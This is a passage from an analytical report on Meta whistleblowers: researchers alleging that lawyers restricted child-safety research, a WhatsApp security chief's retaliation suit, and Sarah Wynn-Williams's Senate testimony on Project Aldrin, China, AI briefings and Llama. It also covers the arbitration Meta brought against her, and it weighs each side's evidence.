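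Meta meanwhile lowered the headset's minimum age from 13 to 10, under the code name Project Salsa. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) cited an internal presentation that called the change an "alternative" way to deal with pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find and remove underage users. Lowering the age limit reduces the number of users who count as underage. The presentation also mentioned growth as a benefit. Sattizahn said outside experts had advised Meta to study the effects on users first, but Meta did not wait to do so.

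### What the lawyers changed

Sattizahn and Savage were two of six researchers who had sent Congress a joint disclosure in May 2025. The others were anonymous at first, and two still worked at Meta. The group also filed with the SEC and the FTC, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025). Their central claim was that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers took control of research into harm.

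By their account, each researcher working on a sensitive subject was assigned a lawyer who reviewed the plan, the data and the report. The lawyer could rule out a question or a whole method, or stop an interview. Lawyers told researchers to have outside contractors collect the data, so that the contractors could erase anything too sensitive before Meta received it. Lawyers also cut passages from finished reports and limited who could read them. Research rules already required staff to delete raw data within 90 days, so there might be no other record of what a cut passage said.

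Sattizahn's most specific example concerns a study in which women reported emotional harm. He says that a lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotion or psychological well-being from later surveys, and that when he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

The six backed their sworn declarations with thousands of pages of documents. A letter to Zuckerberg from ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) is a useful guide to this material because its footnotes match each claim to an exhibit or a declaration. Documents support the claim that Meta had a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking. Extra review is not sinister in itself, since universities also require it for research on vulnerable people, but they do so to protect those people rather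 than the institution.

The lawyers' own messages are more damaging. Senator Richard Blumenthal read several aloud from the Washington Post's report. In one, a lawyer advised a researcher to phrase a question to "ensure that participants do not volunteer information about users under 13". She also checked that he had not asked adults whether their children used the headsets. When he said he had not, she answered, "Okay. That's great."

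American privacy law helps explain the advice. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. If a service is not aimed at children, this duty applies only once its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. A company may therefore avoid the duty by not finding out users' ages, and a lawyer who thinks only about liability will advise it not to ask.

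The evidence for deletion is weaker. In the same messages, the lawyer told the researcher that he could not destroy answers he had already collected, which counts against a general policy of erasing evidence. The senators' letter says that staff deleted reports of abuse and altered findings to look better, but it cites only the declarations of Sattizahn and Savage for this. Both declarations are sworn, first-hand accounts that rely on memory.

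Meta cited privacy law in response to the allegation that it had deleted material from the German interview, in which a boy said strangers had propositioned him and his younger brother. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the law requires a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn answered that the mother had consented, that the team had not questioned the younger boy and that it had recorded nothing to identify him. His reading of the law is too narrow, since European rules protect identifiable information about people of any age, and a recording made in a family's home may well count. But according to PBS, the final report also left out the boys' allegations, and privacy law doesn't explain that, because the report could have described them in one sentence without identifying anyone.

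Meta also said its lawyers never edit results. Sattizahn says they edited nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosure. Drafts showing the lawyers' changes would resolve this better than either side's statements.

### Did Meta write less down?

Critics of Meta often argue that it responded to the leaks by producing less written evidence of harm. Savage's testimony fits this. She said scrutiny tightened so quickly that a year later she could not have published her reports from the first half of 2022. Both witnesses also confirmed to Senator Ashley Moody that staff had been advised to avoid words such as "illegal" and to include lawyers in their research correspondence so that attorney-client privilege would shield it from opponents in court.

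Records of what Zuckerberg knew may have become scarcer too. When Sattizahn joined in 2018, teams prepared slides for sessions they called "Zuck reviews". He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that after 2021, managers still said they discussed sensitive subjects with Zuckerberg but stopped naming him as someone who had seen a researcher's work, explaining that they didn't want to leave a trail. If that is right, the lack of later documents naming Zuckerberg is weak evidence of what he knew.

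Meta's main reply is that it approved nearly 180 studies and never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people. The whistleblowers agree that there was no blanket ban, and say they carried out many of the studies themselves. The survey with the 44 per cent figure began 15 months after Haugen testified. Nobody has published a count of studies for the years before the leak, so the claim that Meta produced less evidence overall remains unproven.

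It is also hard to know how far the leak caused the restrictions. The "see no evil" culture Béjar described already existed when Haugen testified, and one lawyer gave "regulatory concerns" as the reason for avoiding data on children. But in August 2022 a senior member of the legal team mentioned Haugen's "leak" in written comments on the age study, so the lawyers were at least thinking about it. Bosworth told staff in February 2025 that leaks made the company less likely to change.

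The documents support the narrower claim that lawyers steered researchers away from recording the presence of children under 13, and that staff received advice on making sensitive records harder for outsiders to obtain. Meta's approval of 180 studies does not contradict this.

Some studies ended for reasons that are hard to defend. In early 2024 Sattizahn planned research on how to protect users before Meta brought Instagram videos into its headsets. Two managers cancelled the first study on 8 April, calling it "not viable". When he pressed them, one said it focused on 10- to 12-year-olds. Sattizahn pointed out that his research brief excluded that age group in its opening lines, and he says he got no reply.

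Meta also points to the protections it has introduced for teenagers, chiefly parental controls and, since September 2024, Instagram Teen Accounts, which apply stricter settings by default. Its own research showed that few families used the controls. In one Instagram survey, 2 per cent of parents had turned them on, and Sattizahn remembered rates of between 2 and 10 per cent in virtual reality. Default settings are an improvement because parents don't have to find them and turn them on. But they still depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, which was the subject of the study it cancelled.

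### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp in 2021 and says he was its head of security. In September 2025 he sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four WhatsApp managers. He alleges in *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Baig, 2025) that a security exercise in September 2021 showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data. WhatsApp encrypts the content of messages, so the dispute is about other information, such as contacts and profile photographs.

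He also alleges that criminals were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day, and he estimates that outsiders copied the names and pictures from 400 million profiles daily. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (2025) pointed out that WhatsApp has roughly 3 billion users, so at that rate outsiders would copy every user's profile about every eight days. The estimate is more plausible if it counts the same profiles repeatedly, but then it exaggerates how many people were affected.

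Baig says he raised his concerns with his manager, then more senior executives and finally Zuckerberg. He describes two years of retaliation in response, including lower performance ratings and micromanagement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg he had gone to the SEC and a month after he told the company about a retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor, as Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reported.

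Meta gave poor performance as its reason. The timing favours Baig, but the ratings could support either side. His poor ratings began before he contacted any regulator, which is what one would expect if Meta is right about his work, or if his managers resented his internal warnings.

The court has not reached that question. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit without prejudice, so Baig may try again. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Beeler held that Baig had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported any such fraud or breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* listed no later ruling by June 2026.

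The decision exposes a gap in the law, because an engineer can warn an employer that it is breaking an FTC privacy order and still fall outside the main federal law that protects whistleblowers at listed companies. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) described Baig's complaints as largely about possible violations of such an order. The decision did not settle whether WhatsApp's data was safe.

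### Two more names in 2026

In July 2026, two of the anonymous researchers behind the 2025 disclosure let their lawyers identify them. Joshua DeFriez, called "Charlie" in the documents, studied virtual reality. William Sevedge, called "Delta", worked on wearable devices such as smart glasses. Both joined Meta in 2022. Several of the exhibits on the Social Issues Protocol and the lawyers' role came from DeFriez, so he matters both as a source and as a possible victim of retaliation.

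Meta dismissed both men in 2026, according to a letter their lawyers sent to Senator Chuck Grassley, which Grassley (2026) forwarded to Zuckerberg and three other executives. DeFriez had posted the Washington Post's article on an internal forum in September 2025, and human resources deleted the post. His manager then told him that human resources had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. He learned in January that his job would end in March. Sevedge lost his job in May, on a day he was due to travel for a research project.

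Meta cited a reorganisation, but the lawyers say each man had excellent reviews and, as far as they know, was the only person on his team to go.

They argue that Meta could have identified both men from details in their declarations and from its logs of who had opened which files. In November 2025 Meta's lawyers asked Sattizahn who Charlie and Delta were, but a court upheld his objection to answering. The lawyers tried again when they cross-examined him in the New Mexico trial in February 2026. By then Meta had given DeFriez notice, which suggests either that it was not yet sure of his identity or that it wanted confirmation on the record. The monitoring DeFriez describes began before the six went to Congress, so if he is right about the motive for his dismissal, his internal complaints may have contributed to it as much as the disclosure did.

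## Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir and Senate testimony on China, 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams left Facebook in 2017, before Jason Sattizahn or Cayce Savage started there, so her evidence is older than theirs, but she worked much closer to Zuckerberg. A former New Zealand diplomat and international lawyer, she joined in 2011 after pitching her own job to the company. She arranged meetings between its leaders and heads of government and worked on the team that handled China policy.

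Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in 2017. She says the firing followed her complaint that her manager, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, became Meta's chief global affairs officer in January 2025. Meta says it dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded. It has not published the investigation, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was.

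Wynn-Williams accepted $780,000, according to Meta's argument as reported in Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, and signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to speak ill of a company. Meta invoked the clause within days of her memoir's publication. *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026) reported that she still could not discuss the book when she gave a lecture in London in November 2026. Journalists have therefore had very little chance to press her on the gaps in her account.

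### The memoir

*Careless People* came out in March 2025 and sold 60,000 copies in its first week, according to Ortutay (2025), in *Former Facebook exec tells Senate committee company undermined national security with China*. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Whisteblower Files Lawsuit, Accuses Company of 'Coercive Surveillance'*, wrote that the book describes a toxic workplace culture that Zuckerberg and other executives fostered. In the book, Zuckerberg has little interest in politics at first, then takes personal charge of the projects that excite him, above all China. The book portrays Sandberg as a manager who expected personal loyalty from her staff, and Kaplan as a political operator who judged policy by its effect on the company's standing with governments.

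Senators read out two passages on how Meta's leaders made decisions (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). In one, Zuckerberg complains that his staff are "compromising with the dying industry rather than dominating it", meaning the news business. In the other, board members discuss which industries have had to overcome accusations that they endanger society and, according to Senator Dick Durbin, settle on tobacco as a model. Both scenes depend on Wynn-Williams's memory of conversations at least seven years old.

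In written answers to Senator Cory Booker after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), she said that top executives called serious harms "brand", "communications" or "stakeholder" issues and passed them to junior employees who had no authority to fix them. Sophie Zhang, who worked in a different part of the company, similarly described fake accounts that nobody would take responsibility for.

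Myanmar is her gravest example. From August 2017, the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims into Bangladesh, after people had used Facebook for years to spread hatred of them. The memoir describes a time when the company relied on a single Burmese-speaking contractor in Dublin to review posts. Journalists had reported the same shortage by 2018, and that November Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence.

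Wynn-Williams's written statement that the company took no action that might have helped is too absolute, because by 2015 it had translated its rules into Burmese and hired a few more reviewers. But her comparison with China is strong. According to documents in her securities complaint, Facebook agreed that same year to hire at least 300 moderators for a censorship system in China, where it had no permission to operate.

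The memoir also covers a confidential document, leaked in the spring of 2017, about Facebook's ability to tell when users aged 13 to 17 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "like a failure". Wynn-Williams told senators that the company passed such signals to advertisers, and that a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an advertisement for a beauty product. Facebook said in 2017 that the document was an Australian researcher's analysis of anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements.

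Her own documents partly undercut that reply. In an internal chat shown at the hearing, a policy director asked about research on the emotional state of young mothers, referred to "my apparently morally bankrupt colleagues" and acknowledged "a level of behavioral targeting". But the chat doesn't establish her allegation that advertisers could buy access to sad teenagers as a category. In her written answers she cited a 2016 marketing article on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application on inferring personality from users' messages. Companies patent many things they never use, so neither source adds much. Her best evidence is her own recollection that, when she objected, a business leader answered that advertisers badly wanted to reach 13- to 17-year-olds and that "we should be trumpeting it from the rooftops".

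Meta called the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and false accusations about its executives. Several current and former employees also disputed it on social media when it came out. These objections matter most for the scenes and conversations, where readers have only Wynn-Williams's memory to rely on, and least for the China claims, for which she kept documents. She testified that former colleagues had contacted her to say they remembered the same meetings, but this is hearsay, since she didn't name them.

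She also had reasons to be angry with Facebook, and she took part in some of the work she now condemns. Both facts are reasons to check her interpretation of the internal emails, though they don't change the emails' contents.

### Project Aldrin and the censorship tools

Wynn-Williams was the only witness at the 9 April 2025 hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley. Many of the harshest statements in the transcript came from senators as leading questions, to which she answered "Correct" or "That's my understanding".

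A year earlier she had filed a 78-page complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, accusing Meta of misleading investors and regulators about China. The Washington Post obtained the complaint and reviewed the accompanying internal documents. Its report, which Muffett (2025) reposted as *Zuckerberg's Meta considered sharing user data with China, whistleblower alleges*, remains the fullest public account of her evidence.

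China has blocked Facebook since 2009. In 2014 Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that if they wanted more services there within three years, they needed "to start intensively working on this now". He set up a China team, and the work became known as Project Aldrin. Wynn-Williams testified that no other project she saw was "so centrally led" by Zuckerberg, who took weekly Mandarin sessions with employees and travelled to China more than to any other country. His email and his public behaviour at the time, including a 20-minute speech in Mandarin to students in China, support her on this point.

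In her prepared testimony (Wynn-Williams, 2025), she said Meta had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test custom censorship tools for China. By her account and the documents, the system built in 2015 included software that searched for restricted terms and a "virality counter" that sent any post with more than 10,000 views to a "chief editor", who could remove it. The chief editor could also switch off the service in a region such as Xinjiang, on anniversaries such as that of the Tiananmen Square killings, or everywhere during "social unrest". One proposal the company sent to the senior propaganda official Lu Wei would have let Hony Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, decide what content was lawful, including posts by foreigners travelling in China.

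She also told the BBC that Zuckerberg had considered hiding popular posts until Chinese officials had checked them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Engadget's *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool* pointed out that the New York Times had already reported on such a tool in 2016. The newspaper said then that it had no indication Facebook had offered the tool to the Chinese authorities. Wynn-Williams's documents go further, recording a review of the system with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. She testified that officials tested it and asked for changes, such as ensuring it could filter images.

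Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the Post it was "no secret" that the company had wanted to operate in China. He said it had dropped the ideas it explored, as Zuckerberg announced in 2019. In that reply, he didn't dispute that the tools existed. His reply also fairly answers the claim that Facebook censored China's internet, because the service never opened there.

Wynn-Williams blurred this distinction in her prepared testimony by describing tools that "silenced and censored" the Party's critics. A tool without users in mainland China could not have silenced people there. She was inconsistent about Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Facebook did have users. She first said that the virality counters were "not just installed but activated" in both places. A few minutes later, when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about the chief editor's reach, she replied that, as she understood it, the company "planned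 to cover" both. A working counter in Taiwan would be much more serious than a plan for one, and nobody produced a document at the hearing to settle the question.

Another exhibit has the same weakness. Hawley read out an internal chat in which engineers discussed a "phase zero" to test whether they could recognise traffic from China. They would identify all the traffic that China already blocked, then have Facebook block it instead. One called it a "good way to build trust", and another wrote "let's do it". The chat is good evidence of the engineers' attitude, but Hawley took it as approval to go ahead, and Wynn-Williams could only agree that this was her understanding.

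### Access to user data

Wynn-Williams testified that she watched executives "decide to provide" the Chinese Communist Party with access to user data, "including that of Americans". Her evidence differs greatly depending on whose data she means.

It is strongest for users in mainland China and Hong Kong. In August 2014, Facebook's privacy staff discussed whether to assure the Irish data protection commissioner that Hong Kong users would keep the same protections as Americans and Europeans. After talking to the China team, one of them wrote that in exchange for permission to operate, Facebook would give the Chinese government access to Chinese users' data, "including Hongkongese users' data". Staff expected to make this concession, but the company never had to because the deal fell through.

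Hawley overstated the email's contents when he returned to it later in the hearing. He said it showed that the company had agreed to deploy censorship tools in Hong Kong, and Wynn-Williams agreed. But the part he read aloud concerned data, and according to the Post's dates, staff wrote the email before the company built the tools.

Wynn-Williams's warning about Americans' data concerned point-of-presence servers, which internet companies use to store copies of material in distant countries so that their services run faster there. She said Facebook could not separate American from Chinese data on such servers, and Chinese law gives the security services access to data that companies hold in the country. If an American exchanged messages with a Chinese user, both sides of the conversation might be stored on a server in China. When Hawley asked whether the Chinese government could then read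 the American's data, she replied, "potentially, yes".

Employees saw the plan's security risks. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2025) cited a 2015 internal paper, "Aldrin Security Risks", which discussed Chinese espionage against intellectual property and dissidents. Wynn-Williams described a note in which a security engineer said the plan crossed their own red line but not Zuckerberg's. She had no document showing that Zuckerberg read the warnings, but said it was "unthinkable" that he didn't know of them, because the risk was the hardest part of the plan. Her inference is reasonable, given how closely he ran the project.

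*Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company's Stunning Complicity with China* (2025), a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office on the day of the hearing, described without Wynn-Williams's caution a plan to store American data in China and give the Party access to it. Hawley also argued at the hearing that the talks broke a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order that barred Facebook from misrepresenting how private its users' data was. The argument is weak if Facebook never carried out the plan, but it would apply if the counters ran in Hong Kong without users' knowledge.

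The other route she described was a "physical pipeline" between the two countries. This was the Pacific Light Cable Network, an undersea cable meant to link Los Angeles with Hong Kong. Ortutay reported that these plans never materialised. Wynn-Williams credited Congress, but the decisive step came in 2020, when a group of government agencies led by the Justice Department recommended refusing the Hong Kong connection on security grounds. Their recommendation supports her view that the cable was a risk. It also means the Chinese government did not get Americans' data this way, as she acknowledged.

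### The dissident's account

Guo Wengui was a Chinese billionaire who had moved to the United States and accused Communist Party officials of corruption. Wynn-Williams testified that when Beijing demanded that Facebook delete his account, "they did it", and that the company then lied to Congress about it.

The documents on this point are among her strongest. According to internal notes of a meeting with Zhao Zeliang, a senior internet regulator, he suggested that action on Guo would show the company's willingness to "address mutual interests". Staff listed the options of doing nothing, doing something or doing more than Zhao expected, and noted that if they could do nothing, "there will be an impact on our cooperation". In 2017 Facebook took down a page connected with Guo and restricted his account. Hawley said that a first suspension, that April, had followed these conversations, and that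 Facebook had called it a glitch.

Meta says Guo broke its rules by publishing other people's passport numbers, social security numbers and home addresses. CBS News noted that the company gave a similar explanation in 2017, so the explanation predates the hearing. A US jury convicted Guo of fraud in 2024, but that has no bearing on why Facebook acted seven years earlier.

Both explanations may be true, since Guo could have broken the rules and Facebook could have enforced them because an official asked. The official's request is a plausible reason for the enforcement because Facebook's cross-check programme often left up posts by other prominent users that broke the rules. The documents prove that an official applied pressure and that staff took it seriously. Hawley went further in a letter to Zuckerberg the day after the hearing, saying they proved Facebook acted because of Chinese pressure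 (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *'We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth'* (2025)). Proving that would require the record of how the company handled the complaint against Guo. The whistleblower complaint also says that Zuckerberg personally agreed to act against the account, but the notes made public don't show his part in it.

### The $18 billion business

Wynn-Williams said Meta executives sought Beijing's favor to "build an $18 billion dollar business in China". She called the company's claim that it does not operate its services there "another lie".

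The figure is accurate and comes from Meta's own accounts, but it can't measure what Meta gained by courting China. According to *Senators vow to continue probe of Meta over its China record*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report, the money comes from businesses based in China that buy advertisements on Meta's apps. Most of these advertisements reach customers in other countries, because people in China cannot ordinarily use Facebook. China is Meta's second-biggest market by advertiser location and supplied about 11 per cent of its revenue in 2024. This business did not require censorship tools or data centres, and it grew after Zuckerberg gave up on Project Aldrin.

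Meta responded that "we do not operate our services in China today". That is true of Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't address the company's past activity there. Wynn-Williams testified that Oculus, Facebook's headset business, entered China in 2014 with a strategy of "playing dumb". According to her complaint, Facebook covertly launched several social apps in 2017 through a Chinese company that a Facebook employee had created. The New York Times reported on one of them, a photo-sharing app called Colorful Balloons, that summer. In a 2025 letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked Meta for records on Colorful Balloons and five other apps, including Boomerang and Hyperlapse. Investors might well have wanted to know about a secret launch in a country where the government had banned the company's main product.

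She also told Durbin that the lead independent director on Meta's board had been "on the payroll for the China project". Independent directors are supposed to have no such ties to management. She offered no document at the hearing to support her claim.

### What Facebook told Congress

Wynn-Williams said flatly that Zuckerberg had lied to members of Congress. The hearing dealt with three past statements, and not all of them deserve to be called lies.

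The clearest case involves Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, rather than Zuckerberg. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in November 2017, Senator Marco Rubio asked whether the Chinese government had applied any pressure to block Guo's account. Stretch answered, "No, Senator", and said the company had reviewed a report on the account "through regular channels using regular procedures". The second statement may be accurate, but if the meeting notes are genuine, the first was false. It was a lie only if Stretch knew about the meeting, and nobody has shown that he did. But a general counsel preparing to testify about a particular account should at least have found out.

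In 2018, Zuckerberg answered questions from Senator Patrick Leahy about whether Facebook would comply with Chinese demands for censorship and surveillance, and whether it had built tools to do so. He replied that because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, the company was "not in a position to know exactly" how the government would apply its laws on content. Wynn-Williams called this inaccurate because the company had by then been talking to the Party for four years and had made hundreds of decisions.

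Zuckerberg's sentence gives the impression that Facebook had little idea what Beijing wanted, when officials had already tested its censorship system and asked for changes. Taken literally, the sentence is hard to prove false, because nobody can know "exactly" how a government will apply its laws to a service it hasn't admitted. But the reply was seriously incomplete. It left the question about the tools unanswered and misled Leahy on the subject he had asked about. The omission became plainer in 2019, when Zuckerberg said in a speech at Georgetown University that he had worked hard to enter China but that the two sides could never agree on what it would take. He had negotiated over the terms, so he knew a great deal about them.

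Senators Hawley and Blumenthal made Zuckerberg's testimony sound worse than it was. Hawley said Zuckerberg had sworn that he "just had no idea" what the terms would be, and Blumenthal suggested that the company had denied the chief editor's existence. In the words Blumenthal quoted, Zuckerberg neither claimed to have no idea of the terms nor denied that the chief editor existed.

Facebook once declined to attend a hearing on human rights, saying it had "no business operations in China", a statement Durbin called "disingenuous at best". But he held that hearing in March 2010, before Wynn-Williams joined the company and four years before Project Aldrin began, so her evidence doesn't show that the statement was wrong when Facebook made it.

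### What she could know about AI

Wynn-Williams's claims about AI are the most relevant to Meta's present ambitions, and they vary more in quality than her other claims. In her prepared testimony, she said that from 2015 Meta briefed the Chinese Communist Party on "critical emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence", with the explicit goal of helping China outcompete American companies. She drew a "straight line" from these briefings to Chinese military AI that uses Llama. In her written answers, she added that the models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were "built on" Llama.

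| Claim | How she could know | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook briefed Chinese officials on AI from 2015 | She worked on China policy at the time | Documents on a meeting planned for 2017 |
| The aim was to help China outcompete American firms | She says she has the "value proposition" documents | Her description of them |
| The briefings led to military use of Llama | Inference after she left | A Reuters report on Llama, which doesn't deal with the briefings |
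| DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are built on Llama | Press reports and company posts | True of some smaller DeepSeek models, but not of the main ones |

There is no good reason to doubt that briefings took place, since Wynn-Williams was in a position to know and the sales pitch she described makes commercial sense for a company seeking a favour. She said Facebook told officials that with its help China need not depend on American suppliers such as Cisco and IBM, and that it offered advice on efficient data centres and on photo tagging, which uses AI to recognise faces. Grassley and colleagues add that in 2017 employees planned to meet China's internet regulator to discuss AI and other subjects. Their letter asked Meta whether any such meeting had happened, so they evidently couldn't tell from the document they had.

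What Facebook disclosed in these briefings is much less clear. When Hawley asked whether Facebook had briefed officials on AI once or regularly, Wynn-Williams answered that this was "a great area of investigation". Senator Chuck Grassley asked what technology the company had provided, and she again recommended an investigation. Grassley had said in his opening remarks that the People's Liberation Army also received the briefings, but she didn't repeat this in her testimony.

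Some of what Wynn-Williams listed was public. Her written answers mention server designs, storage equipment and racks, and the Open Compute Project publishes designs for these. Facebook started that project in 2011 to share its data centre designs with anyone who wanted them. The briefings therefore didn't necessarily transfer secrets, but they could still have helped China, because a tutorial from the engineers who made a design is more useful than the published version.

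Senators have also gone beyond the evidence here. A release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal, Johnson, & Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration*, announced that whistleblower documents revealed an attempt to build artificial intelligence with the Chinese government. In the letter it introduced, the senators accuse Facebook of planning censorship tools and access to user data, but on AI they only request records.

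The claim of a "straight line" to Llama has little support, since Wynn-Williams had left years before the model existed. In October 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta disputed the report's significance. According to Roll Call, a spokesperson cited China's own heavy spending on AI and the many other open models available. Meta also said that its terms prohibited military use, but such terms are hard to enforce against a foreign army once anyone can download the model.

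The researchers could have downloaded Llama even if Facebook had not briefed any officials in 2015. A briefing on photo tagging would have been of little use to them, because language models work differently. To connect the briefings to the researchers' use of Llama, Wynn-Williams would need to show that the same people or institutions were involved, or that the early contacts influenced Meta's later decision to release its models, but she showed neither. She also told Grassley that Chinese researchers had used Llama for "AI weapons", which is more than Reuters reported.

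At the hearing, Wynn-Williams made clear that she was repeating other people's claims about DeepSeek, saying it had been "widely reported". In her written testimony, she made the bolder and less accurate claim that the Chinese models "would not be possible without" Llama, citing an Amazon post about "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". Distillation means training one model to imitate another. DeepSeek first trained its large model, R1, from a base model of its own. It then used R1 to write about 800,000 sample answers and trained six smaller existing models, including two Llama models, on them. This added R1's skills to Meta's models, so the post is not evidence that R1 itself came from Llama.

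Her broader point is partly true. DeepSeek's first general-purpose language model, released in November 2023, followed much of Llama's published design, as did Alibaba's early Qwen models. Meta's openness saved Chinese developers time. But Wynn-Williams also wrote that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models needed about a tenth of Llama's computing power, and a reduction that large suggests their engineers did a good deal of original work.

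She also speculated about Meta's motive, suggesting that the company would benefit from a strong Chinese open model because it could then present itself as the American alternative. Hawley developed this into a theory that Facebook gained from helping DeepSeek. She had not seen any decision about Llama being made, so her opinion on this carries about as much weight as any other informed outsider's.

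### What the inquiry has produced

On 10 April 2025 Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to testify under oath at a second hearing. Meta had already declined to say whether he would, and Zuckerberg doesn't appear to have accepted. Fifteen months later, Hawley wrote to him again about the first hearing, in a letter his office published as *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026).

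Other senators have also had trouble getting answers from Meta. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had asked the company for records by 21 April 2025. It told Zuckerberg that internal records it had reviewed corroborated reports of the memoir's claims about China. Those records support her memory, but Blumenthal's office described them as whistleblower documents, so they probably aren't independent of her. In September 2025, Grassley and two colleagues asked about Project Aldrin and the meeting on AI. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained the following March that Meta had still not fully answered. They also sent Meta a list of document titles from whistleblowers and requested the files.

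In a July 2026 letter, Hawley said his subcommittee was investigating whether Meta's executives had made false statements to Congress and whether anyone had obstructed the inquiry. He asked Meta to explain in detail, by 14 August, anything in Wynn-Williams's testimony that it disputed. The request was sensible because Meta had called her testimony "riddled with false claims" without listing them all. He also argued that Meta had never obtained a judgment that any of her statements was false. That is true but not very informative, since Meta's case against her is about a contract and doesn't require it to prove falsehood.

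Meta did not respond to a request for comment for *Hawley Investigates Meta's Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (McKinnon, 2026), and no public reply to the letter has appeared. The subcommittee has not published any findings. After the 2025 hearing, Hawley raised the possibility of referring the matter to the Justice Department, to which Wynn-Williams had already complained. Neither the department nor the Securities and Exchange Commission is known to have brought a case. Meta still holds much of the correspondence that could settle the disputed points, including what employees told Chinese officials about AI.

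## Meta's legal action against Wynn-Williams, 2025 to 2026

Wynn-Williams spoke freely in the Senate, but since March 2025 an arbitrator's order has forbidden her to criticise Meta almost anywhere else. The order enforces a contract she signed on 7 September 2017, two weeks after Facebook fired her.

*Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the document that opened Wynn-Williams's lawsuit against Meta, reproduces the contract's main terms. She agreed not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its officers, its products or her departure. The clause made no exception for true statements. It let her express opinions in good faith in later jobs if they were not disparaging and revealed nothing confidential. In return, Facebook promised not to issue disparaging statements about her. The contract also required disputes over it to go to arbitration,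 a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides instead of a court.

Meta stresses that she accepted $780,000. She says she could not afford to refuse. She had two small children, was still dealing with complications from a nearly fatal childbirth, and needed the agreement to keep her health insurance. She also needed it to recover more than $300,000 that she says she had spent on company travel, including Zuckerberg's hotel rooms. She says Facebook repaid only about $18,000 of this. Her legal training makes it hard to argue that she misunderstood the agreement, but a claim of duress depends on whether she had a reasonable alternative to signing.

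### The emergency order

On 6 March 2025, the day after Macmillan announced *Careless People*, Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher warning of a possible defamation claim. The next day Meta instead began arbitration under Wynn-Williams's severance contract. This made Meta's task much easier, because it needed to show only that she had criticised the company, whereas a defamation case would have required it to dispute the truth of particular passages.

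The emergency hearing took place on 11 March, the day the book came out in the United States, and Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old staff records, then sent the resulting order to an address that worked. Macmillan, the book's publisher, attended and argued that the arbitration agreement did not bind it (Insurance Journal, 2025). The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, accepted that he had no power over Macmillan. The next day he issued an interim order against Wynn-Williams alone.

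Gowen wrote that Meta had "established a likelihood of success" on its contract claim and would suffer irreparable loss without emergency relief, according to KQED. This means he found that the contract probably bound Wynn-Williams and that she had probably broken it. He did not decide whether the book was true, and his order applies whether or not she believes her statements.

Meta has overstated the ruling. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published" (Fortune, 2025). Gowen had not found the book false or defamatory, and he had let publication go ahead. In June 2026 Meta told the Associated Press that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke her agreement, according to ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026). That is closer to the truth,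 but it presents a provisional finding as final.

The order forbids Wynn-Williams from disparaging Meta, promoting the book "on a book tour or otherwise", or repeating her earlier criticisms. She must also, as far as she can, stop the book's distribution and retract what she has already said. The same restrictions apply to her lawyers and agents. PPC Land reports that her British lawyer, Ravi Naik, told the BBC he understood this to include him. The order preserves the exceptions in her severance contract, and shops can still sell the book.

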